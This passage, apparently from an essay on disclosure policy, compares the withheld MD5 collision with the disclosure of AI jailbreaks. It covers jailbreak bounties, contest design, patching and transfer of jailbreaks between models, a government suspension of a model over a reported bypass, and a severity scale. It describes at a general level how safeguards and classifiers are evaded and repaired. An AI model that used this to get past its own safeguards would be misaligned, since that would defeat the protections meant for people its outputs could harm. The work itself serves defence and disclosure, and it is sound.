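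Anthropic acknowledged that entrants had two advantages over a real attacker. They learned quickly from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have watched for people who repeatedly triggered them and updated the classifiers in response. The result therefore shows that determined outsiders could defeat one fixed set of classifiers within a week under these easier conditions.

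Anthropic published how many people tried its jailbreak challenge and how many succeeded, as it had for its private bounty in 2024. HackerOne helped run the challenge, and its *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* lists the successful techniques only in general terms, as Anthropic did. Neither company published the winning prompts with its results.

| Offer | Who pays | Winning result | Who judges | Who receives the method | What the winner may publish |
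|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertainKey, 2004 | An outside company | An MD5 collision | The sponsor, by comparing hashes | Nobody has to | The winners had already published their pair |
| Xie and Feng, 2010 | The finders | A different 64-byte collision | The finders | Everyone, since Stevens published it | Everything |
| Todd's SHA-1 reward, 2013 | Todd and other donors | A SHA-1 collision | A program | Nobody has to | Everything, and claiming the reward makes the pair public |
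| Anthropic's public challenge, 2025 | The owner | Answers to eight questions | Software, then Anthropic | Anthropic | What Anthropic's disclosure policy allows |
| OpenAI's biological bounty, 2026 | The owner | A universal jailbreak | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nothing without OpenAI's consent |

### What other AI companies accept

Few other companies invite reports of jailbreaks. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study for the USENIX Security conference of 2026, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. They took the companies from lists kept by the research firm Gartner, then looked for each one's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines.

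Piao and colleagues found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies, or 36%. About 40% paid for reports of some kind, but only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. They also counted how often those policies explicitly accepted or rejected each kind of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
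| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions that a model then follows) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies' bug bounties mostly cover flaws that could harm their customers or expose their own property. Jailbreaks fit this pattern badly because the user gets what they asked for and any victim is likely to be someone else. Google gave a similar reason for excluding jailbreaks, writing that they affect only "a user's own session". That test is sensible for stolen data, but it leaves out people the user might harm with the answer. Google also thought that preventing jailbreaks completely might be infeasible. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour do not suit bug bounties because developers cannot fix them directly, but it now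 pays $50,000 for a biological jailbreak.

The study is more informative about large companies than small ones. Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaking by name. Companies whose policies do not mention AI may still accept such reports. Piao and colleagues point out that the coding company Cursor fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy did not cover AI. Their record of policy changes ends in August 2025, before OpenAI made its biological programme permanent. Even so, the owner of a randomly chosen AI product is unlikely to have promised to pay for jailbreaks.

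### A prize from the finder of a jailbreak

Suppose someone who finds a universal jailbreak announces the discovery, withholds the jailbreak, and promises $10,000 to the first other person who finds one in the same model.

Independent confirmation would be more useful for AI jailbreaks than it was in 2010, when anyone could check Xie and Feng's pair without a contest. Screenshots of a jailbreak prove little, so if a stranger succeeded under published rules, the public would have much better evidence that the model's safeguards can fail. But this would not show that the original finder's jailbreak works, just as Stevens's success revealed little about the method that Xie and Feng were hiding.

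The value of the confirmation also depends on the model. FAR.AI had already found many working jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so another would add little, but a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 would be news. FAR.AI put the cost of finding one by random search above $14,000, so a $10,000 prize might go unclaimed. Outsiders could not then tell whether the safeguards were strong or the prize was too small.

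A contest could also push a developer that ignores an email to act, particularly if its customers are watching strangers compete to break its product. But the developer cannot fix a jailbreak it has not seen, so the finder would also have to send it the method. FAR.AI's leaderboard applies similar pressure without recruiting contestants.

The contest itself would create new dangers. Stevens attacked a public algorithm on his own computers, whereas these entrants would attack a service that other people were using. In Anthropic's challenge, four entrants got all eight answers and two more got seven. In a similar contest on a live model, each of them would have a powerful technique, but only the winner would have been paid. If each of four successful entrants had a 10% chance of keeping or selling the method for harmful use, the chance that at least one did so would be 34%. If each had a 1%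 chance, it would be about 4%.

Entrants might also get into trouble with the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that trying to obtain harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI. But a safe harbour may not protect people who look for jailbreaks if the company's programme excludes jailbreaks. The sponsor cannot solve this, because only the service's owner can permit attacks on it.

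The risk of a contest also depends on what the winner does with the method. The program that Stevens released did little harm because attackers already had more useful collisions. A universal jailbreak of a well-protected model could give attackers something they lacked, and it would keep working until the developer noticed and fixed the flaw. That could take a long time if the finder held the contest because the developer was not responding.

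Asking for private entries would not help much if they went only to the finder sponsoring the prize. Entrants could not tell whether the sponsor already had a jailbreak or was a criminal trying to buy one cheaply. Publishing a hash of the method in advance would prove only that some text existed. Even an honest sponsor would end up with a collection of working jailbreaks that they could not fix.

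### Making such a contest safer

A developer could avoid several of these problems by running the contest on a test copy of the model. Entrants would have permission, real users would be unaffected, and the developer could study every attempt, including failed ones. Leaks would still be a risk, because a jailbreak that defeats the copy will probably defeat a live model with the same safeguards. Anthropic reduced this risk in its 2024 and early 2025 bounties by testing classifiers before releasing them, which gave it a chance to fix weaknesses first.

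Harmless target questions would make the answers safer. The developer could set the test copy's classifiers to guard an invented subject, such as an imaginary sauce recipe, and pay anyone who got the recipe. If the developer published the recipe's hash beforehand, anyone could check a winning answer almost as easily as people checked Xie and Feng's pair, provided the recipe was too long to guess and entrants had to recover it exactly. But classifiers trained to protect a sauce recipe may be stronger or weaker than those trained to block help with chemical weapons. A winning technique might also work on the real subject, so the entrant would still have to keep it private.

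Private submission works best when entrants send the method straight to the developer and a copy to a trusted tester, who can confirm that it arrived and check whether it worked. The rules should also state when the secrecy ends, as the SHAttered team did. Rewards for partial results and for different methods found later would give unsuccessful entrants a reason to submit what they have. This costs the developer more than a single prize, but the developer can use each additional method to improve the safeguards.

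These changes answer most of the objections, but they require the developer's cooperation. A finder has the best reason to hold a contest when the developer will not reply, but in that case cannot hold it safely. Models whose weights are public are a partial exception, since the finder can run a copy without anyone's help. But the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so an unfixed jailbreak of such a model may work for years.

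A finder with money could do more good by adding it to someone else's reward, as people could with Todd's Bitcoin fund. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would receive jailbreaks, notify every affected developer and pay finders from a fund supported by the AI companies. Such an organisation could accept submissions about a company that does not answer email, but it could not force the company to act on them.

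For AI systems, offering a prize for something the sponsor already has makes good sense in one case. A developer that knows of several jailbreaks could leave them unrepaired on a sealed test copy and use the number that entrants rediscover to estimate how many exist in total. If it knew of ten, and entrants found eight, including four of the ten, a standard estimate would put the total at 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. The real number would probably be higher, because the developer and the entrants would both tend to find the easy ones. By this estimate, repairing the 14 jailbreaks the developer now knew about would leave at least several others in place.

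## Repair: replacing a hash function, updating a model

Finding a jailbreak makes people safer only if somebody then repairs the model. Nobody could repair MD5 this way, because a version without the weakness would produce different hashes and would therefore be a new function. Every program that relied on MD5 had to change, and thousands of companies and programmers had to make that change separately. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can update it for every customer at once, sometimes within a day, but the repair may be incomplete and may interfere with harmless work.

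### The forged certification authority of 2008

Secrecy did gain useful time for people who relied on MD5 in one case, two years before Xie and Feng's announcement. On 30 December 2008, at the Chaos Communication Congress in Berlin, seven researchers showed that they had created a certification authority that all common web browsers would trust. *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) explained what they had done.

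A browser comes with a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. The group bought an ordinary website certificate from RapidSSL, a brand owned by Verisign that still signed with MD5. They had designed their request so that the certificate would have the same MD5 hash as a second one. RapidSSL never saw the second certificate, which gave its holder the powers of an authority. Because the hashes matched, RapidSSL's signature on the first certificate was also valid on the second.

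The attack was hard to time because RapidSSL put a serial number and a validity period into each certificate, and the group had to guess both values days in advance. They computed their collisions on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles and ordered certificates at weekends, when RapidSSL had fewer other customers. Their attempts failed on three weekends, in some cases because RapidSSL signed a second too late, and succeeded on the fourth. The certificates cost $657 in all.

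A criminal who had such a certificate and could redirect internet traffic could have impersonated any website, including that of a bank that had never used MD5. Browsers trusted every certificate authority on their lists equally, so everyone's security depended on the least careful one.

To prevent misuse of their forgery, the group dated it so that it had expired in 2004 and kept its private key secret. They published both certificates, so anyone could check that the hashes matched, but withheld the improvements that had made the attack practical. The general theory had been public since May 2007, and they estimated that a highly skilled team with experience in the field would need at least a month to repeat the work. They released a paper with the details on 11 March 2009, 71 days after the demonstration. They had not initially planned to release their software, but did so on 16 June, explaining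 that the major authorities had moved away from MD5 almost half a year earlier.

Within a day, Verisign stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates, promised to stop using it for all its customers' certificates by the end of January, and offered free replacements. TC TrustCenter, another certificate authority, replied that the attack would not have worked against it because its serial numbers were random. Sotirov and colleagues recommended random serial numbers to any authority that could not drop MD5 immediately, though they called such measures "mere band-aids".

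The most urgent repair therefore took about a day and the rest about a month. The group thought a rival team would need at least that long to reproduce the attack, so secrecy covered most of the dangerous period. This was possible because only a few certificate authorities had to act, and they could change how they signed new certificates without waiting for anyone else. When Xie and Feng kept their method secret in 2010, no comparable group had a task or a deadline.

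### MD5's slow retirement

Old MD5 certificates remained a risk after authorities stopped signing new ones. Any of them could in principle have had a forged twin, and someone relying on one had no proper way to tell. Sotirov and colleagues discussed revoking them all, but acknowledged that this could be expensive and that the likelihood of forgery was quite small. Revoking even a known forgery was difficult, because browsers relied on the certificate itself for the address of the server that could revoke it, and the group's forged certificate had no room for an address. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2012) pointed out in *Chosen-prefix collisions for MD5 and applications* that browser makers could also stop trusting an entire authority, but that would have hurt the authority's honest customers too.

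MD5 was also used outside web certificates. Microsoft issued a security advisory about the attack in December 2008, yet in 2012 the makers of Flame could still use MD5 to forge a Microsoft signature. Facebook's password system still had MD5 at its base when Rivasseau tested it for his 2025 article. A large company may not know everywhere its software uses an old function, and when it finds one of these uses, it may have stored data that it cannot convert.

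Sotirov and colleagues thought people should have phased out MD5 soon after the first collisions in 2004. The certificate authorities still using it in 2008 had ignored four years of warnings, but they acted within weeks of a working forgery. Stevens and colleagues called the industry's reception "heartwarming" and concluded that they had finally made a convincing argument. The public demonstration probably did more for users than the 71 days of secrecy, which mattered only because the demonstration had made the authorities hurry.

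### How fast a developer can repair a hosted model

The owner of a hosted model can retrain a classifier or the model itself, close the accounts of people who misuse it, or switch it off. Some repairs have been quick. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found an attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with instructions that hijacked the agent, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI reports that it fixed the flaws within one business day. According to VentureBeat, outside testers had also found seven universal exploits in the product before its launch, and OpenAI had fixes in place by the time it launched.

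The speed of a repair also depends on noticing the attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate, describes a hypothetical developer that patches its model every 24 hours. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak might get only a few answers before the next patch, because most of the work in a real attack happens away from the model. If the developer notices each jailbreak immediately, and jailbreaks appear at random times of day, the average wait for a patch is 12 hours. If nobody notices a jailbreak for a month, daily patching makes almost no difference. For this reason, Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, a policy it admits has "real costs" for its relations with them.

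Developers can also look for attacks themselves. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent so that OpenAI can fix them before criminals use them. A developer that finds a flaw first can repair it quietly, without negotiating an embargo.

None of this helps if the company does not act, and Barton-Cooper could not tell whether xAI was acting at all.

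### Why a repair may not last

A patch that blocks one prompt may miss another that uses the same idea. Suppose a technique has ten variants, and each independently has a 20% chance of surviving the patch. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A developer that tests only the reported prompt could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

The example safety case proposes a better test of patching. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it into many variations and gives them to different testers. The developer can then see how much each tester gets out of the model before patching stops them. This test is also more realistic, since testers in an ordinary trial may find too few jailbreaks to show whether patching works.

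Attackers also invent new methods as developers block the old ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tracks this change with a collection of dated examples, some from archived daily copies of a website that listed current jailbreaks. The paper describes how somebody discovers a jailbreak and shares it on social media, and many others then adopt it. A detector trained once will gradually face attacks unlike those it learned from, so the paper studies detectors that keep learning. Withholding a working prompt can delay widespread copying, which is when a developer most needs time, but it doesn't stop people from inventing their own.

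### Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models

When one company repairs its model, other companies' models remain unchanged. In April 2025 CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a warning about two techniques that affected several AI services. Someone who found these techniques and told only one developer would have left the others' models exposed.

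Researchers' measurements of how often this happens vary widely. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested prompts written for one model on others, and the most transferable attack succeeded about 43% of the time on average. If success on each model were independent, an attacker who tried such a prompt on three other models would have about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once.

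A jailbreak's success on one model is probably not independent of its success on another, because models resemble one another to different degrees. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, in 380 pairings, measuring how similarly the two models in each pair represent text internally. Very similar models always shared many weaknesses. Some less similar models did too, so a company cannot assume that its model is safe just because it works differently from a rival's.

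Attacks developed on a small model may fail on a much larger one. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a model with 7 billion parameters to create images meant to defeat safeguards, then tested them on GPT-5. With the images, 26% of requests succeeded, barely more than the 24% that succeeded without an attack. The paper attributes the poor result largely to the difference in size.

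These studies do not give a single transfer rate that a finder could apply to a new jailbreak, so the finder or the developers would have to test it on each model. Pliny's withheld jailbreak of July 2026 reportedly worked on every model tested, which suggests that at least some techniques work far beyond one company's models.

### Fable 5: from release to suspension

In June 2026 the American government restricted a commercial AI model because of a reported jailbreak. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the restriction the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

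Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

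On Friday 12 June the government demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Shortly after 5 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. American export rules can treat access by a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

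Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

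### What Anthropic and an outside reviewer reported

On the night of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that Lutnick had not given specific details of the danger. Officials had provided only verbal evidence, and Anthropic had to infer which report had alarmed them. Anthropic described the report's findings as a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass.

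On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had tried the same task on eight less capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had not exposed any of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusually dangerous.

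Amazon had not published its report, but Anthropic had shown it privately to Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who runs Luta Security. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. She thought the model had given them the ordinary defensive help that programmers need every day, and that no developer could remove that ability without making the model worse at defence.

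Her account mostly supports Anthropic's but qualifies the phrase "previously known". The researchers knew about the flaws because they had planted them, but the model could not have read about them beforehand. Finding them is better evidence of skill than recognising a published flaw, and the same skill could help an attacker find flaws in new code. The weaker models' results still matter more for judging the danger, because an attacker who could use one of those models gained little from bypassing Fable 5.

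Anthropic had chosen Moussouris as a reviewer, so she was not wholly neutral, although she also sat on a Commerce Department advisory committee. About 100 security professionals supported her position in an open letter, which Kahn described in Fortune on 15 June. Moussouris said her colleagues had not read the report. Their letter is good evidence that experts valued the model and knew of others with similar abilities, but it cannot confirm what Amazon found.

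### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026). It did cite legal powers, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies one that covers emerging technologies essential to national security and another that covers goods at risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm notes that the department had previously treated remote use of software as outside export control. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

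David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a fuller explanation on X. He claimed that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had received 90 minutes' notice and no earlier warning of a security threat. An official told Axios the two sides had already talked for hours that day. These accounts conflict mainly over how much chance Anthropic had to respond.

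Unnamed officials offered other reasons. One told Axios that the government was worried about models at or above the level of Mythos and did not see other models as the same kind of threat. Someone familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it.

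In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's part in the decision. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is CAISI's view, weak safeguards were probably not the whole reason for the order.

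Each explanation calls for a different repair. A better classifier would address Amazon's technique, but not a general fear of Mythos-level models or distrust of Anthropic's management. The terms on which Lutnick lifted the controls suggest that trust mattered a good deal. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. When he partly relaxed them four days earlier, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) said it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

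### What the new classifier fixed and what it cost

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure does not cover related techniques or jailbreaks in general.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, but Anthropic's announcement of 30 June gives no figure for the increase. The company's researchers did measure false alarms in an earlier system. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they counted how many of 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from real users that system refused.

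Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests but blocks one harmless request in 200. Out of 10,000 requests, it would block about 50 harmless ones and almost always the malicious one. About 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

Blocked requests still go to Claude Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so a malicious user might still get the answer from an older model. The repair makes sense if officials wanted to keep people away from the most capable model, but it does much less to keep this information from attackers.

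In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that the new safeguards were slowing down defenders, as she had feared. Many organisations that need help with their security will never qualify for Mythos 5, and Fable 5 now sends some of their work to a weaker model. Her earlier claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour was too pessimistic if "fix" means blocking Amazon's technique, but she was right that blocking it would also obstruct defenders. Without a false alarm rate, nobody outside Anthropic can say by how much.

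### A flaw that officials knew about and the public did not

In 2008, Sotirov and colleagues published their proof, withheld the method, and told everyone which practice to stop. In June 2026, the government published neither proof nor method, so customers learned that a serious danger might exist but not what it was or how to protect themselves. A company that had built Fable 5 into its own software could only find another model and wait.

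Officials may have had a good reason for silence, because if they knew that a foreign group was using the jailbreak, explaining how they knew could have exposed an intelligence source. But the public could not tell whether officials were protecting a source, overreacting or pursuing a political quarrel. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been urging emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Without Amazon's report or the government's evaluation, outsiders had to choose whom to believe, much as they had in the dispute over Pliny's screenshots.

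The order also drew attention to the flaw. The public learned on 12 June that somebody had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and by 15 June Moussouris had publicly described the technique in general terms. This did little immediate harm because Fable 5 was offline. A developer that suspends a model can allow open discussion of a jailbreak while it works on a repair, an option that nobody had with MD5. But the protection covers only the suspended model, and the weaker models that could produce the same findings were still running.

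Suspension provides that time, but defenders lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, as did everyone who used it for unrelated work. Suspending a model could also discourage reporting. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that the order might make AI companies less open with the government. A researcher who expects a narrow finding to lead to the suspension of a widely used product may also hesitate to tell officials. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun work on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

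Anthropic could begin a repair because Amazon had given it the report. If the government alone had known the method, Anthropic would have had 90 minutes to find and fix an unspecified flaw. Officials can keep a jailbreak from the public and still protect people, as long as the developer gets enough detail to reproduce it.

### Models that nobody can recall

Export controls and emergency patches do not work on a model whose weights people have already downloaded. The developer can release a safer version, but cannot make anyone install it. Separate classifiers do not solve the problem either, because anyone who has the model can run it without them.

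An open-weight model resembles MD5 in that the people who hold copies have to make the change themselves. A bank that replaced MD5 in its own systems protected itself and its customers, but someone who wants help with an attack has a good reason to keep the old version of a model, because the jailbreak still works on it. The most dangerous users will therefore be the last to change, though honest users may upgrade and a company that offers the model as an online service can add its own safeguards.

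Withholding a jailbreak of an open-weight model therefore cannot provide time for a complete repair. But until the method becomes known, withholding it can give services that host the model time to protect themselves, and can delay misuse by people who would not have found the method on their own.

| | MD5 | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can fix it | Nobody can fix the function; each organisation that uses it must replace it | The company that runs the model | The developer can release a new version, but each holder decides whether to use it |
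| How fast | About a day for RapidSSL's new certificates; many years for all uses | One business day for the attack on ChatGPT Agent; under three weeks for Fable 5, including talks with the government | Days or weeks for a new version; no limit on how long old copies stay in use |
| How completely | Fully, wherever someone replaces it, apart from old signatures and stored data | Often only the reported technique, with some harmless requests blocked as well | Only in updated copies, and a user can remove separate safeguards |
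| Who else is exposed | Anyone who trusts a signature from an organisation that still uses MD5 | Possible victims of misuse, and companies whose models have the same weakness | Possible victims of misuse, and companies with similar models |

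## Who is told, how severity is judged and when the method is published

Xie and Feng had no vendor to notify, because MD5 had no owner who could change it and nobody had a list of the organisations that used it. They chose for themselves when to publish the method, and did so in March 2013, 27 months after announcing the collision. Someone who finds a jailbreak in a hosted model can usually identify the company able to fix it, and the two can agree in advance when to publish the method.

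### Deadlines and coordinators

Coordinated disclosure sets a rule for when secrecy ends. The developer acknowledges the finder's report, then builds and tests a fix while both sides keep the finding secret. They publish once the fix is out or the deadline has passed, even if the developer has done nothing.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of 30 days for disclosing critical and high-severity flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, and 45 days for less severe ones. The release of a patch can also trigger disclosure. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, generally discloses flaws in publicly available systems within 60 days of telling the developer. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* allows a longer wait if both sides agree and the developer is making an honest effort to fix the flaw.

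A deadline can pass before a flaw is fixed. By November 2026 Anthropic knew of fixes for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to software maintainers, though some of those reports may have been recent. The company says it tries to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them.

Anthropic is more cautious about flaws in its own products. In its general bug bounty terms, it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to tell anyone that a flaw even exists until it confirms in writing that they may. The rule sets no date, so Anthropic could prolong the secrecy by delaying its confirmation. The deadlines it sets for other developers prevent them from doing the same.

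A coordinator can help when the finder and the developer do not trust each other, or when a flaw affects many companies. CERT/CC, which has done this work since 1988, receives a report, contacts the affected vendors, helps them agree on an embargo and publishes an advisory once fixes are in use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave value this arrangement because no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. But CERT/CC cannot make a vendor write a fix, so much of its influence comes from the prospect of publication. In 2010 it could have passed Xie and Feng's method to large software makers, but their only remedy would still have been to stop using MD5.

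The threat of publication is weaker with jailbreaks, because a finder who publishes a working prompt after a developer ignores the deadline may hurt people who had nothing to do with the delay. The finder can still embarrass the developer without giving attackers the prompt, by announcing that the model is vulnerable and that the developer has had 60 days to fix it.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

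How carefully a finder needs to guard a jailbreak depends on what it would let an attacker do, and AI developers have had no common way to describe that. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its five levels are informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

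An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
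| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeping it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no fix in sight, if it becomes much worse when combined with another open flaw, or if one of the model's answers is dangerous enough to need a response on its own.

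Capability gain is scored first, and a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 with no further scoring, on the reasoning that a jailbreak which gives attackers nothing new cannot be severe, however widely it works. The score also falls if many of the model's answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is rated CJS-0 because ordinary tutorials contain the same material.

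Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show why timing matters. This flaw in a Java logging library, made public in December 2021, let attackers run code on other people's servers. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would be high and the assessor would go on to score the other three axes. A technique that could find only this flaw would score zero for breadth, but that zero would not stop the scoring. Reviewers could also raise the final level because the model had revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software.

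Now suppose somebody jailbreaks a present-day model and the model finds Log4Shell. Every scanner already detects this flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if the technique is public and works on the first try. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but the attacker's other tools have improved.

A jailbreak's severity rating can therefore fall even if nobody fixes it. If a company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers can already get that model's help, so jailbreaks of better-protected models are rated less severe. This is reasonable for a finder who wants to know whether keeping one jailbreak secret will protect anybody, but it is a poor measure of the total danger, which the weakly protected model has increased. The rating also depends on who makes the comparison. Anthropic ran its own tests when it concluded that weaker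 models could match what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5, and a developer has an interest in a low score.

The discoverability axis has a more basic problem. Anthropic gives a full score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and a zero to one that needs months of specialist work "and/or" that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A jailbreak that is easy to find but that a trusted reporter keeps confidential fits both descriptions, and it should get the full score. In FAR.AI's tests, for example, working jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 were so common that a reporter's silence about one would hardly slow an attacker.

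Even for a hard jailbreak, the rule could lead a developer to the wrong priorities. A secret jailbreak scores lower than an otherwise identical public one, so a developer that worked through its reports in order of severity might leave the secret one until it leaked. But the developer has the best chance of preventing harm while the method is still secret. One remedy would be to record a second score for how severe the jailbreak would be if the method became public tomorrow.

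### Rating the withheld MD5 attack

Anthropic did not design its scale for hash functions, so any rating of Xie and Feng's attack is only an illustration. Rating it is still useful because the scale separates what an attacker can do with a method from how hard the method is to obtain.

| Axis | December 2010, method secret | February 2012, Stevens's program public |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, or slight if shorter collisions count as a gain | The same |
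| Breadth | Low, since it works on one hash function and leaves no free choice of text | The same |
| Ease of weaponization | Low, at about 2^47 calls for each collision | Mixed, with a finished program but about 2^50 calls |
| Discoverability | Zero, since it needs months of specialist work | Full score |

A strict assessor would stop at the first row and give CJS-0 on both dates, because by 2010 attackers already had faster and more useful attacks on MD5. A more generous assessor might give a low score for the 64-byte length and continue to the next row. Stevens's release would then have raised the total, because anyone could now download an attack, but a single-block collision would have been no more useful to an attacker than before.

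Keeping an attack method secret makes it harder to discover, which can delay attackers. The delay protects people only if the method would have given attackers a new capability. The method used to forge a certification authority in 2008 met that condition. An assessor would have scored it high for capability gain and low for discoverability, so publishing it immediately could have done serious harm.

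The exercise leaves out the best argument for Xie and Feng's caution: other people might have improved the method. Anthropic's assessor compares a jailbreak with the tools available on the day of the assessment, and an assessor in 2004 could not have foreseen how much faster attacks on MD5 would become by 2009. Anthropic lets reviewers raise a level when two flaws are worse in combination, which resembles the worry that somebody might have combined the single-block technique with a chosen-prefix attack. It is unclear whether reviewers could still raise the level after a zero for capability gain had stopped the scoring.

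### Who should do the grading

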